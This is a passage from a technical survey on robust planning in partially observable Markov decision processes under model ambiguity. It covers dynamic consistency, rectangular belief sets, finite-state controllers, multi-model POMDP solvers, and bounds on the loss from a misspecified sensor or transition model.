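The physician example does not show a second difficulty, because its test was uninformative. Suppose the operator knows only that P(bad) lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and will hear one signal from an alarm with accuracy 0.8. After the signal, the operator can either name the machine's state and earn 1 if right, or call a mechanic and earn 0.7 for certain.

Before the signal, the best plan is to trust the alarm, which is right with probability 0.8 whatever P(bad) is. No plan guarantees more, since even an operator who knew that P(bad) = 0.5 could earn only 0.8. If the alarm sounds, the operator's set of beliefs for P(bad) becomes 0.632 to 0.903. In the worst case, answering "bad" is right with probability 0.632, so calling the mechanic, which earns 0.7, looks better. After silence, the same holds for answering "good". An operator who replans after the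 signal therefore always calls the mechanic and earns 0.7 instead of 0.8.

Calling the mechanic looks better after either signal but worse beforehand, which violates dynamic consistency. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) defines this property roughly as the requirement that if two plans are the same today and one will be at least as good tomorrow whatever the decision maker learns, that plan must be at least as good today.

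Reward-to-reach can't fix this, because the operator hasn't earned anything yet. The set of beliefs leaves out the probability of the signal under each model. P(bad) = 0.3 is the worst case after an alarm, but it also makes alarms less common (0.38 against 0.62) and silence very reliable. Rasouli and Saghafian's recursion minimizes separately after each signal, so it gives 0.7 here, although the worst-case expected total they set out to maximize is 0.8.

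Epstein and Schneider's condition for consistency is rectangularity, applied to distributions over the whole course of events. A distribution can be formed by combining one model's probabilities for the next signal with conditional probabilities after each signal, which may come from a different model in the set for each signal. A rectangular set contains every distribution formed this way. Given standard axioms for worst-case preferences, they prove that choices are dynamically consistent exactly when the set is rectangular and the decision maker updates each of its members by Bayes' rule.

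We can enlarge any set to its smallest rectangular superset. For the operator, this superset includes a distribution where both signals have probability 0.5 and P(bad) is 0.632 after an alarm and 0.368 after silence. The first belief comes from P(bad) = 0.3 before the signal, and the second from P(bad) = 0.7. Together they describe an alarm with accuracy 0.632. With the larger set, the operator would call the mechanic from the start. This plan is consistent, but the operator chooses it only to guard against an alarm less accurate than the one they know they have.

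Epstein and Schneider find the same drawback in the urn from the first section, where the probability of blue is between 1/6 and 1/2. A bet on "blue or green" wins with probability 2/3, while a bet on "red or green" has a worst-case probability of 1/2. But if someone announces that the ball is not green, the worst-case probability is 0.4 for red and only 1/3 for blue, so the preference reverses. (If the ball is green, both bets win.) The rectangular superset removes the conflict by letting the probability of red range from 0.2 to 0.56, although exactly a third of the balls are red. The worst-case probability for "blue or green" then drops to 0.44, so "red or green" looks better from the start. Epstein and Schneider accept that consistency is problematic here, but defend it where people naturally describe their uncertainty one step at a time, such as in a random walk whose chance of moving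 up lies in some interval.

Whether a set is rectangular depends on the order in which information arrives. Epstein and Schneider note that if the announcement were about red instead of green, the original set for the urn would already be rectangular. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, warns that statisticians often call a set rectangular without saying for which order. A set of priors combined with a known sensor is rectangular for someone who learns the state before the signal, but generally not for someone who learns the signal first. If every signal is possible in every state, only a set with a single prior is rectangular for both orders.

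This explains why rectangularity over hidden states doesn't guarantee a consistent plan in a robust POMDP. This kind of rectangularity follows the order in which the system moves, from state to signal, but the decision maker sees the signals and may never see the states. In the alarm example, nature makes a single choice about the hidden state, so the hidden model is rectangular, but the operator's plan is still inconsistent.

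### Keeping the plan or replanning

Past rewards are one part of a wider disagreement about what should count when the decision maker chooses again. Rasouli and Saghafian count them because the objective is the total, and a physician who ignores the first treatment lowers the worst-case total from −54.5 to −55. Epstein and Schneider's axioms let a choice depend only on what can still happen. On that view, it is strange for the 50 to decide how to treat the patient now, since it is lost either way.

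To keep to the plan, the operator has to count events that did not occur, because counting past rewards is not enough, as we saw. For each model, this means remembering the probability of the signal that occurred and what the plan would have earned after the other signal. Trusting a silent alarm contributes 0.56 to the expected reward if P(bad) was 0.3, and 0.24 if it was 0.7. Including these amounts, saying "bad" after an alarm gives a total of 0.8 in both cases. Calling the mechanic gives 0.826 in the first case but only 0.674 in the second, so the operator sticks to the plan. But someone who has just heard an alarm may well ask why what the plan would have earned after silence should matter.

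Lim and Park describe another way to justify the plan. If the game against nature has an equilibrium, the plan is also optimal for a decision maker who holds nature's equilibrium strategy as a prior, and it remains optimal after they update that prior. In the example, this prior is P(bad) = 0.5. An alarm raises it to 0.8, which is high enough for the decision maker to say "bad". The robust belief update from the previous section would produce the same belief. But Lim and Park point out that such a prior depends on the decision problem, so it need not be what the decision maker believes after seeing the data. They suggest asking whether it would be reasonable to act on the updated prior, and doubting the plan if it wouldn't.

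Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, treat updating as a game against a bookie who chooses a distribution from the set. The operator's two answers come from different versions of this game. Trusting the alarm guarantees 0.8 if the bookie has to choose before the alarm, but the operator can't do better than 0.7 if the bookie can choose again after hearing it. A machine's condition doesn't change in response to its alarm, so the first version describes the operator's problem better.

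Lim also takes the plan made in advance as the benchmark, since it is consistent with both the original set of priors and the known sensor. One of Lim's examples shows how replanning can go wrong. A new policy is equally likely to be harmful or beneficial. The average size of its effect is the same in both cases and is known only to lie between 1 and 3, so its expected effect is zero. A signal reports whether the policy is harmful, with accuracy 0.8. An analyst who computes the worst case separately after each report assumes a size of 3 after bad news and 1 after good news. Averaged over the reports, approving the policy regardless of the signal then appears to lose 0.6 rather than zero. A more accurate signal makes this apparent loss larger.

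Lim concludes that replanning from the updated set is justified only if the priors agree on everything the data can reveal, and the ambiguity about the rest is separate for each group of states that the data cannot distinguish. The operator's set fails the first requirement because P(bad) = 0.3 and P(bad) = 0.7 imply different alarm frequencies.

These arguments assume that the decision maker can keep to a plan. A program that runs a fixed policy can, but people often don't. Lim and Park mention a regulator that publishes an approval rule and then rejects a drug that satisfies it. They propose that a decision maker who expects to replan should allow for this from the start, by assigning probabilities to the possible data and evaluating each plan by the choices that will still look right once the data arrive. An operator who will call the mechanic after any signal should therefore count on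 0.7, even though the best plan would guarantee 0.8 if followed.

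## Limiting the policy's memory or the list of models

Storing a set of beliefs together with past rewards soon becomes impractical, and the decision maker may still want to replan. Analysts can avoid both problems by limiting the policy to a small, fixed memory, so that no beliefs need to be computed, or by limiting the models to a finite list of complete ones, so that ordinary beliefs are enough. Either way, they choose the whole plan in advance.

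### Pairing the controller with the hidden process

A finite-state controller has a finite set of memory states and starts in one of them. In memory state n it draws an action from a distribution δ(a | n), and after a signal z it moves to memory state η(n, z). A policy that remembers only a window of recent signals is a special case. In many papers the action also depends on the latest signal, so the controller needs fewer memory states.

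For the machine, consider a controller with three memory states:

- In "calm", it runs the machine. After silence it stays in calm, and after an alarm it moves to alert.
- In "alert", it also runs the machine. After silence it returns to calm, and after another alarm it moves to repair.
- In "repair", it repairs the machine and returns to calm, whatever the signal.

The machine is good or bad, so there are six pairs of a hidden state and a memory state. With known probabilities, the next pair depends only on the current pair and on chance, so the pairs form a finite Markov chain. If nature picks from a set U(s, a) of joint distributions over next states and signals, the worst-case value of a pair satisfies

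V(s, n) = Σₐ δ(a | n) · min over p ∈ U(s, a) of Σₛ′ Σ_z p(s′, z) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′, η(n, z)) ]

This is the Bellman equation of a finite robust MDP in which only nature still has choices. It treats the hidden state as visible, which is harmless because the analyst's calculation uses that state but the controller does not.

Suppose the daily wear probability lies between 0.05 and 0.2, the alarm has accuracy 0.8, the machine starts out good and γ = 0.9. The worst case is then a wear probability of 0.2 in both calm and alert, and the controller guarantees a return of 5.75. A simpler controller, which repairs as soon as an alarm follows a day of running, guarantees only 4.99. No policy can guarantee more than 6.95, the worst-case value when the operator can see the wear, so a larger memory could raise the guarantee by at most 1.2.

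### When the true model is fixed

The equation lets nature choose a different distribution in each memory state. If nature can change its choice at every step and sees enough to work out the controller's memory state, the computed value is the exact worst case. But a fixed model must use the same distribution in calm and alert, which leaves nature fewer options, so the controller earns at least the computed value. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) proves this bound for every finite-state controller.

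For uncertain wear the bound is exact, because 0.2 is the worst choice in both memory states. In the two-signal example of Bovy and colleagues, the hedging policy is a controller with one memory state per signal, so the equation gives 62.67, although the policy earns 66⅔ under every fixed q. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, relates this gap to whether nature can observe the controller's memory.

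The gap arises only when the policy has more than one memory state. Forcing nature to use the same distribution in all memory states would close it, but the set for the pairs would then no longer be rectangular, and without rectangularity even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard.

In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) instead start from a given policy and ask how far the observation probabilities can deviate from the nominal ones before the policy fails. They prove that, for a finite-state controller, a deviation that may change at every step only needs to depend on the memory state, not on the whole history. Their search algorithm is sound and converges both for this case and for a constant deviation. In the machine example, with wear known to be 0.1, the three-state controller earns 7.30 at an alarm accuracy of 0.8,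 and still earns at least 7 if the accuracy is at least about 0.735. This threshold is the same whether the accuracy is constant or changes at every step, because lower accuracy doesn't help in any of the six pairs.

### Searching for a controller with convex optimization

Finding a good controller is much harder than evaluating one, because the controller's probabilities and the values of the pairs are both unknown and the equation multiplies them together. The problem is NP-hard even when the models are known and the controller has a single memory state.

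Suilen, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization*, treat policies that react only to the latest signal, in models whose transition probabilities lie in intervals. They require the value of each state to be consistent with every model in the set, which gives infinitely many constraints. Since a linear function on a polytope takes its minimum at a corner, they keep only the constraints for the corners. To deal with the products of unknowns, they use the identity

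2yz = (y + z)² − y² − z²

and replace the nonconvex part by its tangent at the previous solution. This produces a convex problem, which they solve and then linearize again around the new solution. After each round they compute the policy's exact worst case. They stop if it meets the target, and otherwise start the next round from the computed values.

The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of possible next states. *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) avoids listing them. For fixed values of the next states, nature's choice is a linear program. Every feasible solution of the dual program gives a lower bound on nature's minimum, and the best of these bounds equals the minimum. A constraint that must hold for every model is therefore equivalent to a few constraints with additional unknowns, and the number of unknowns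 grows by at most a factor of |S|.

Cubuktepe and colleagues add memory by applying the method to pairs of hidden and memory states. In each round they approximate a product yz by ŷz + ẑy − ŷẑ, where ŷ and ẑ are the previous values, and allow only moderate changes from those values. They then solve a linear program and compute the new controller's worst case. If the worst case has improved, they accept the controller and allow larger changes in the next round. Otherwise they return to the previous controller and allow only smaller changes.

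One of their test problems is a spacecraft that can switch among 36 orbits to avoid other objects. The probabilities of switching correctly and of locating the objects can lie anywhere between 0.50 and 0.95. With five memory states, the problem has 349,480 states. In a sample trajectory, the resulting controller switched orbits 4 times, while a policy without memory switched 17 times. Under the full intervals, policies computed for the nominal model raised the probability of a close encounter by up to 60 percentage points. The 2020 method of Suilen and colleagues ran out of memory on all but the smallest version of this problem, where it did slightly better.

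In a second problem, an aircraft had to avoid an intruder whose behavior was uncertain. The controller for the narrowest range of intruder behavior guaranteed a success probability of only 0.55 when evaluated against the widest range.

Both methods return a controller that is only locally optimal, but its worst-case value is valid. Cubuktepe and colleagues define robustness against a fixed model, but their constraints treat each pair separately. With more than one memory state, their values are therefore lower bounds of the kind described above.

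### Pessimistic iterative planning

The convex methods also need the number of memory states in advance. Galesloot and colleagues instead train a recurrent neural network, whose memory is a vector of numbers that it updates after every observation, and extract a controller from it. They repeat four steps:

1. Take one POMDP from the ambiguity set, compute an approximately optimal belief policy for it, and simulate this policy.
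2. Train the network to imitate the simulated decisions, and cluster its memory vectors into a small number of memory states. This gives a finite-state controller.
3. Compute the controller's worst-case value by solving the equation for the pairs.
4. Use the values of the pairs to find a new POMDP in the set that is bad for this controller, and return to step 1.

Step 4 is a linear program that requires the same distribution in all memory states, so its result is a genuine POMDP. The program weights all memory states equally, however often the controller visits them, so the POMDP it finds may not be the worst one. After 50 rounds, the method keeps the controller with the best value from step 3.

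They compared the method with that of Cubuktepe and colleagues on four problems with roughly 4,000 to 14,000 states. The Aircraft problem is again collision avoidance, and the others are grid worlds with an opponent. The table shows the worst-case expected cost of reaching the goal, so lower is better. For iterative planning, it gives the median of 20 runs.

| | Aircraft | Avoid | Evade | Intercept |
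|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex optimization, 3 memory states | 116.03 | 20.07 | 37.97 | 31.57 |
| Convex optimization, 9 memory states | 116.58 | 29.51 | 39.78 | 101.12 |
| Iterative planning, at most 9 memory states | 103.91 | 18.29 | 37.95 | 47.82 |
| Lower limit for any policy (state visible) | 94.24 | 18.05 | 31.19 | 16.99 |

A controller with nine memory states can imitate one with three, so the best achievable cost cannot rise with memory. The convex method's costs do rise, probably because it gets stuck in worse local optima. With 16 memory states, its cost on Evade reached 147.39, while iterative planning stayed near 38. Iterative planning did worse on Intercept, where the agent has to gather information. This is likely because, under the approximation in step 1, the state will be visible after one step, so gathering information has no benefit.

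The paper also tests whether step 4 matters, by training on POMDPs chosen without regard to the controller. Choosing models that were bad for the controller clearly helped on Aircraft and Intercept. On Evade, some of the simpler choices did about as well. On Avoid, always using the upper ends of the intervals did slightly better, which the paper attributes to coincidence, while the other simple choices did very poorly.

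The value from step 3 holds for the returned controller regardless of how the network was trained. The rounds are not guaranteed to converge, and the paper calls it an open problem whether such a guarantee is possible.

### A short list of models

If the analyst can list all the models that might be true, they can use the belief again. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* gives the example of protecting an endangered bird species, for which several experts propose different models. One of the n models is correct throughout, but the decision maker does not know which one.

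The reduction in *Multi-Environment POMDPs* makes the number i of the correct model part of the hidden state. The new hidden state is a pair (s, i) in which i never changes and s follows model i. All transition and observation probabilities of this larger POMDP are known. The only unknown is the initial probability of each i, so nature's choice of a model becomes a choice of initial belief. The paper calls the result an adversarial-belief POMDP, and its value is

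max over π of min over b ∈ B of R(π, b)

where R(π, b) is the expected return from initial belief b. For a fixed policy this return is linear in b, so some single model is always among the worst choices. Nature gains nothing by randomizing after it has learned the policy.

For any prior over the models, Bayes' rule now updates the probabilities of the machine's condition and of the models together. In the earlier example, the alarm has accuracy 0.9, or 0.1 if someone has wired it backwards. The operator hears it once just after a repair, when the machine is certainly good. Later, when the machine is equally likely to be good or bad, the operator hears the alarm again and must name the machine's condition.

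An operator who ignores the signal after the repair can't guarantee more than a 0.5 probability of being right. The operator can do better by using that signal to test the wiring, then trusting the later signal if the first was silence and reversing it if the first was an alarm. This plan is right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 under either wiring.

For a finite horizon, the paper solves the problem exactly using alpha-vectors. Let α(i) be the expected return of a conditional plan under model i. The decision maker chooses a probability y(α) for each plan to maximize v subject to

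Σ_α y(α) α(i) ≥ v for every model i

This is a linear program, and its dual gives nature's worst prior. The decision maker draws one plan at random at the start and follows it to the end. The resulting policy is optimal among all policies, including those with unlimited memory. Randomizing matters when several plans tie under the worst prior, as with the robust belief update.

The paper also proves that lists can express the same problems whether their models differ in transitions or in signals and rewards. Any list can be rewritten so that its models differ only in their transitions, with a polynomial increase in size. The differences can also be moved into the signals and rewards by keeping a separate copy of the hidden state for each model and letting i determine which copy produces the signals and rewards. But this turns |S| states into |S|ⁿ, or 243 for five models with three states each.

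For discounted infinite-horizon problems, heuristic search value iteration, which keeps upper and lower bounds on the optimal value, can be adapted to find the best worst-case policy. Before each search, the adapted algorithm uses the linear program to find the worst initial belief under the current lower bound, then searches from that belief. It stops once the two bounds are close there. The optimal worst-case value then lies between the bounds, and the policy from the linear program guarantees the lower one.

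The method is practical only with small models and short lists. A bird problem with three states, three actions and three experts took 34 minutes when the experts disagreed about both transitions and signals, 58 seconds when they disagreed only about transitions, and 85 seconds when they disagreed only about signals. With five states, none of the three versions finished within an hour. In a problem where a rover looks for valuable rocks on a 3 × 3 grid, finding the robust policy for two models took about twice as long as solving the models separately. It took 18 times as long for three models and 65 times as long for four.

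### Long lists

For lists with thousands of models, researchers also limit the policy to a finite-state controller. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* considers lists of models that share their states, actions and signals but may differ in transitions and rewards. Its algorithm, RFPG, alternates between finding the listed model in which the current controller gets the least reward and adjusting the controller's probabilities by ten steps of gradient ascent on that model.

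Checking every model separately would take too long, so the method merges models that agree on the effect of an action in a given state. Nature then chooses among the distinct versions of each action. If it could choose freely for every pair of hidden and memory states, it could combine versions that never occur together in one model, and the result would again be only a bound. The verification tool PAYNT instead finds the worst combination belonging to a single model, which gives the controller's exact worst case over the whole list.

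Improving the controller on one model can make it worse on another, so its worst-case value may fall from one round to the next. The algorithm returns the best controller it has found, which may not be optimal even among controllers of the same size.

In one experiment, the agent had to cross a grid with hidden obstacles, and the list contained about 12,000 models. RFPG reached a worst-case value of −206. When trained on only ten of the models, it reached −220 on the full list, while the best competing method trained on the same ten reached −230. On the longest list, with about 131,000 models, picking models at random instead of picking the worst ones gave much poorer and less stable results.

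However long the list is, it gives no guarantee for models that are not on it, even if they lie between listed ones. In the two-state example from the first section, suppose the probability λ of moving to state 0 is the same from both states. With γ = 0.9 and a start in state 0, the system earns 9 for λ = 0 and 10 for λ = 1. The lowest return on a list of just these two models is 9, but at λ = 0.5 the return is only 5. An analyst who wants to cover an interval of λ needs a finer list or a bound on how quickly the return can change with λ.

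### Deep reinforcement learning with a verified controller

RFPG computes gradients over the complete state space, which becomes too slow for large models. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) replace this step with learning from simulated runs. They train a recurrent network by reinforcement learning, extract a finite-state controller that imitates it, and use PAYNT to find the listed model on which the controller performs worst. They then add this model to the training collection, continue training the network, and repeat the process.

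The next table compares average worst-case values after an hour of computation, using the paper's own extraction method, which lets the user set the number of memory states. Higher values are better.

| Problem | Hidden states | Models | RFPG | Deep reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.2 | 294.7 |
| Obstacles | 380 | 12,000 | −205 | −218 |
| Drone | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
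| Avoid, large version | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228 | −171 |
| Moving obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,114 | −87 |

RFPG is better on the small problems and far worse on the large ones. On Drone and Moving obstacles it ran with only one memory state, because with more it could not finish its first round.

The values in the table are exact for the extracted controllers. The networks' values can only be estimated by averaging over simulated runs, and only on the models in the training collection. On the large version of Avoid, the gap between the network's estimated value and the controller's exact value widened during training. A similar imitating network that was not limited to finitely many memory states performed about as well as the original, so the paper attributes the gap to the controller's limited memory. Deploying the network for its better estimated value would mean giving up the controller's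 guarantee.

### Evaluating policies that are not controllers

A policy based on beliefs or on a neural network can have infinitely many memory states, so the equation for the pairs does not apply directly. To evaluate such a policy by simulation, one must first know which model to simulate, so the evaluator has to search for a harmful nature policy. Krale and colleagues describe this search as computationally challenging in itself. If it misses the worst nature policy, it overestimates what the policy guarantees. An imperfect search therefore gives an upper bound on the guarantee, whereas the equation for the pairs gives a lower bound. Krale and colleagues found their own search method accurate in their experiments.

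The choice of test problems matters as much. Krale and colleagues observe that in some robust POMDPs one can find an optimal policy by considering only some of nature's policies. For the machine with uncertain wear, for example, a solver can find the robust policy by assuming the highest wear probability. A good result on such a problem is weak evidence of how the solver would do when nature's best reply depends on the policy. Some of the benchmarks of Galesloot and colleagues may have the same weakness, since training on a simple choice of model worked well on Evade and Avoid. Krale and colleagues propose three benchmarks that rule out this shortcut.

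Even an exact evaluation doesn't show how much better another policy could do. On Intercept, the best controller in the comparison above has a cost of 31.57, while the limit with a visible state is 16.99. These two numbers don't show whether the controller is poor or the limit is unattainable when the state is hidden. Krale and colleagues address this question with upper bounds, which were solid baselines in their experiments.

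## Bounding the loss from a slightly wrong model

An analyst who expects only small errors in the nominal model can use an optimal policy for that model, without solving a game against nature, and ask how much return this policy can lose if the true model is close by. The loss is the best return attainable in the true model minus the nominal policy's return in that model. Most earlier results for POMDPs showed only that this loss goes to zero as the nominal model approaches the true one. Demirci and colleagues give explicit bounds by first bounding the distance between the two models' belief kernels and then applying existing results for fully observed MDPs.

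### From hidden kernels to belief kernels

Let P and O be the true kernels and P′ and O′ the nominal ones. The bounds use three measures of the error:

- e_P is the largest total variation distance between P(· | s, a) and P′(· | s, a) for any state and action.
- e_O is the corresponding distance between the observation kernels.
- w_P is the largest Wasserstein distance between P(· | s, a) and P′(· | s, a).

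Let D be the largest distance between two hidden states, and let E be the largest Wasserstein distance between the two belief kernels at any belief and action. If the state space is compact, then

E ≤ 3D (e_P + e_O)

without further assumptions. (Demirci and colleagues define total variation as twice the largest difference in the probability of an event, so their constant is half as large.) For other state spaces they prove a similar bound in the bounded-Lipschitz distance, a relative of the Wasserstein distance that never exceeds 2, however far apart the states are.

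Suppose only the sensors differ. The Wasserstein distance between two belief kernels is the largest difference they can make to the average of a function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between beliefs. Such a function varies by at most D, so the different signal probabilities under the two sensors change its average by at most D·e_O. The same signal also leads to different beliefs under the two models, and the average distance between these beliefs is at most 2D·e_O. Half of this second bound comes from the different joint probabilities of state and signal, and half from dividing by different signal probabilities. Adding the two bounds gives 3D·e_O, which explains the factor 3.

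We can check the bound on the machine example, with "good" and "bad" one unit apart. If the alarm's accuracy is 0.7 instead of 0.8, then e_O = 0.1 and e_P = 0, so the bound is 0.3. The exact distance was 0.104 at P(bad) = 0.3 and is hardly larger at any other belief, so the bound is almost three times the largest exact distance.

A much smaller constant would fail for other sensors. In an example from Demirci and colleagues, adapted here to the machine, the machine is equally likely to be good or bad and never changes state. One alarm never sounds when the machine is good but misses a bad machine with probability x, while the other never misses a bad machine but sounds for a good one with probability x. Here e_O = x, and the distance between the belief kernels is 2x(1 − x)/(1 + x), which is almost 2x when x is small. The constant in front of D·e_O must therefore be at least 2.

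### Why the sensor needs a stricter measure

Total variation is often too strict for transitions between continuous states. If the nominal model replaces a continuous range of positions with a finite grid, e_P equals 1 however fine the grid is, while w_P shrinks with the grid cells. Demirci and colleagues therefore prove a second bound that uses w_P. It requires that nearby states produce similar signals. For both sensors, the total variation distance between the signal distributions of two states must be at most ℓ times the distance between the states. Then

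E ≤ 3D (ℓ w_P + e_O) + w_P

Displacing the next state slightly changes the signal probabilities by at most ℓ w_P, which replaces e_P. The last term is the displacement of the belief itself. For a sensor that reports a position with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, ℓ is about 0.4/σ, so the bound gets weaker as the sensor gets more precise. Under some regularity conditions, Demirci and colleagues use this bound to show that a policy computed on a grid of hidden states and signals has a loss at most proportional to the size of the grid cells.

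The sensor error has to stay in total variation. Bayes' rule uses only the probability of the observed signal in each state, so it doesn't matter whether two signals are close to each other on some scale. A tiny shift in the signals can carry a lot of information. Four examples show what the bounds need:

- With a perfect sensor, the belief is always certain of the current state, and E equals w_P exactly. The bound must therefore grow at least in proportion to w_P.
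- If the state never changes and two symmetric alarms differ in accuracy by x, then at a belief of 1/2 the belief kernels are x apart. So the bound must also grow in proportion to e_O.
- Suppose a useless sensor reports a random number between 0 and 1. A second sensor divides this interval into n narrow strips, and reports a number from the odd strips in one state and from the even strips in the other. The signal distributions of the two sensors are at most 1/n apart in Wasserstein distance, but the second sensor reveals the state with certainty. The distance between the belief kernels is 1/2 for every n, so a small Wasserstein distance between sensors guarantees nothing.
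- Suppose a sensor reports whether a position is at least 1/2. If the next position is 0 or 1/2 with equal probability, the signal reveals it. If the upper position is 1/2 − 1/n instead, the signal is always the same and reveals nothing. As n grows, w_P goes to zero but E stays at 1/4 or more. Replacing e_P by w_P therefore requires a sensor without such a jump.

One can often calculate the errors from physical quantities. If the nominal model of a sensor with Gaussian noise is off by at most c, e_O is at most about 0.4c/σ. A thermometer with a noise of 1 degree and a calibration error of 0.1 degrees has an e_O of at most 0.04.

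### Borrowing the policy, or the beliefs as well

An optimal policy for the nominal belief MDP assigns an action to each belief. Demirci and colleagues distinguish two ways to use it in the true system. In policy transfer, the decision maker knows the true model and updates beliefs with it, but takes the policy from the nominal model, perhaps because that model is easier to solve. With misspecified beliefs, the decision maker has only the nominal model and also uses it to update beliefs, as is usual when someone has estimated the model from data.

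The undiscounted four-day problem shows the difference between misspecified beliefs and policy transfer. With three days left, the operator should repair the machine if P(bad) exceeds 0.668, whatever the alarm's accuracy. Suppose the operator starts from P(bad) = 0.3, runs the machine for a day and hears the alarm, whose accuracy is 0.7 rather than the assumed 0.8. The correct belief is 0.578, so the operator should keep running the machine, which earns 1.14 on average over the remaining days. An operator who updates with the nominal model arrives at 0.701 and repairs the machine, for a return of 0.9. Since the alarm sounds with probability 0.448, the expected loss is about 0.11. Policy transfer causes no loss from this starting belief. Over all starting beliefs, the largest loss is about 0.15 with misspecified beliefs and 0.12 with policy transfer.

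For discounted rewards, let Λ be the Lipschitz constant of the true optimal value function, meaning the largest change in value per unit of distance between beliefs. The bound for policy transfer is

loss ≤ 2γΛE / (1 − γ)²

If the nominal model's value function also has a Lipschitz constant Λ′, the bound improves to

loss ≤ γ(Λ + Λ′)E / (1 − γ)

The second bound has a short proof. Replacing one belief kernel with the other changes the expected value of the next belief by at most ΛE, and summing the discounted changes shows that the two optimal values differ by at most γΛE/(1 − γ). Similarly, the nominal policy's returns in the two models differ by at most γΛ′E/(1 − γ). If Λ′ is unknown, we have to bound the nominal values using the true ones, which introduces another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

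Misspecified beliefs add a second error, because the decision maker takes actions suited to a belief other than the correct one. A mistake in the belief by a distance d costs at most 2Λd per step, because both the value of the chosen action and the best attainable value can change by Λd. (This step uses the estimate Λ = K_r/(1 − γK), where K is the Lipschitz constant of the true belief kernel and K_r that of the reward, and requires γK < 1.) If dₜ is the average distance between the correct and the computed belief at step t, then

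dₜ₊₁ ≤ K dₜ + u

where u is the largest average distance that a single update with the wrong model can create. At P(bad) = 0.3, one day with the misjudged alarm creates an average distance of 0.096. Demirci and colleagues show that u is at most 3D(e_P + e_O), like E. If the initial belief is right, the total that belief errors add to the loss is at most

2Λ · 3D (e_P + e_O) / ( (1 − γ)(1 − γK) )

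E and u have the same upper bound but can differ greatly in a particular problem. The earlier alarm with accuracy 0.9 and the same alarm wired backwards have identical belief kernels, so E = 0 and policy transfer causes no loss. But an operator who starts at P(bad) = 0.3 and assumes the wrong wiring updates to 0.841 when the correct belief is 0.061, or to 0.061 when the correct belief is 0.841.

### The price of a long horizon

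To compare the terms, suppose that K = 0.5 and K_r = 1 in both models. The table shows by how much each term multiplies 3D(e_P + e_O):

| Part of the bound | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy transfer, using only Λ | 327 | 39,208 |
| Policy transfer, using Λ and Λ′ | 33 | 392 |
| Added by misspecified beliefs | 66 | 784 |

With both Lipschitz constants, the bounds grow roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), and they triple when the beliefs are misspecified. Even so, they guarantee a small loss only if the model is accurate. If D = 1 and γ = 0.9, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 with misspecified beliefs requires e_P + e_O to be at most about 0.0034. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a loss of 1 is a tenth of the largest possible return. For long-run average rewards, the factors of 1/(1 − γ) disappear, but Demirci and colleagues then require K < 1 in both models.

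As with the grid of beliefs, the machine does not meet these conditions at γ = 0.9, because γK < 1 holds in both models only when γ is below about 0.505. At such low values of γ, a repair is never worthwhile, even for an operator who can see the wear. The alarm therefore doesn't affect the decision, and the true loss is zero, but the bound for policy transfer at γ = 0.4 is 0.53 even with the exact E.

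A cruder argument avoids beliefs and their Lipschitz constants. Demirci and colleagues mention that one can compare the two models' distributions over whole histories instead. A policy with misspecified beliefs is still just a rule that assigns actions to histories. Each step adds at most e_P + e_O to the total variation distance between the two distributions, so after t steps the expected rewards differ by at most t(e_P + e_O)R, where R is the range of the rewards. Summing over time, and counting the difference once for the nominal policy and once for the truly optimal one, gives

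loss ≤ 2γR (e_P + e_O) / (1 − γ)²

This bound covers misspecified beliefs without an extra term. For the machine, it is 0.44 at γ = 0.4 but 36 at γ = 0.9, which exceeds the full range of conceivable returns. For the four-day problem, the same argument gives a bound of 2.4, while the largest loss is 0.15. The bound also requires a small e_P, so it doesn't apply directly to a grid of hidden states.

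### A wrong initial belief

The decision maker may know the kernels but start from the wrong distribution over states. If the assumed and true initial distributions are within d of each other in total variation, any policy's returns under the two differ by at most dR/(1 − γ). The policy designed for the wrong distribution therefore loses at most 2dR/(1 − γ). Kara and Yüksel (2018) prove that, under mild conditions, the optimal cost is continuous in the initial distribution with respect to total variation, but not in general with respect to weak convergence.

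Their counterexample is the faulty channel from the section on belief updates, with the squared error of a guess as the cost. After a report of 0, the best guess is 1/3, and the optimal expected cost is 1/6. Someone who believes that the lower state is 1/n instead of 0 guesses about 1/2 after the same report. As n grows, this policy's true cost approaches 3/16, an eighth above the optimum, although the assumed distribution converges weakly to the true one. (The paper gives 3/16 as the limit of the optimal cost for the assumed distribution. That limit is actually 1/8, but the conclusion holds, because 1/8 also differs from 1/6.)

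The distinction matters when the initial distribution comes from data. With a finite number of states, the observed frequencies converge to the true distribution in total variation. For a continuous quantity such as a position, the sample is always a finite set of points, so its total variation distance from the true distribution stays at 1 however much data there is. Kara and Yüksel need further assumptions about the sensor to show that a policy based on such a sample becomes nearly optimal as the sample grows.

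An error in the initial belief can fade as signals arrive. If the kernels are correct, u = 0 in the recursion for dₜ, so the average distance between the beliefs after each step is at most K times its previous value, and it shrinks if K < 1. Kara and Yüksel's earlier condition for filter stability, κ < 1, gives the same kind of decay in total variation. If K < 1 in both models, Demirci and colleagues' bound for long-run average rewards does not depend on the initial belief.

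Errors in the kernels don't fade in this way, because each update can add a new error as large as u. Without filter stability, even the initial error can last forever. For example, if the state never changes and the sensor gives no information, K equals 1 and the belief never changes.

### How much sensor error a policy can tolerate

Kraske and colleagues, as the previous section mentioned, reverse the question. For a given finite-state controller and a nominal observation kernel O₀, they seek the largest δ such that the controller's loss, compared with its own nominal value, stays acceptable for every kernel O with

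|O(z | s′, a) − O₀(z | s′, a)| ≤ δ for all z, s′ and a

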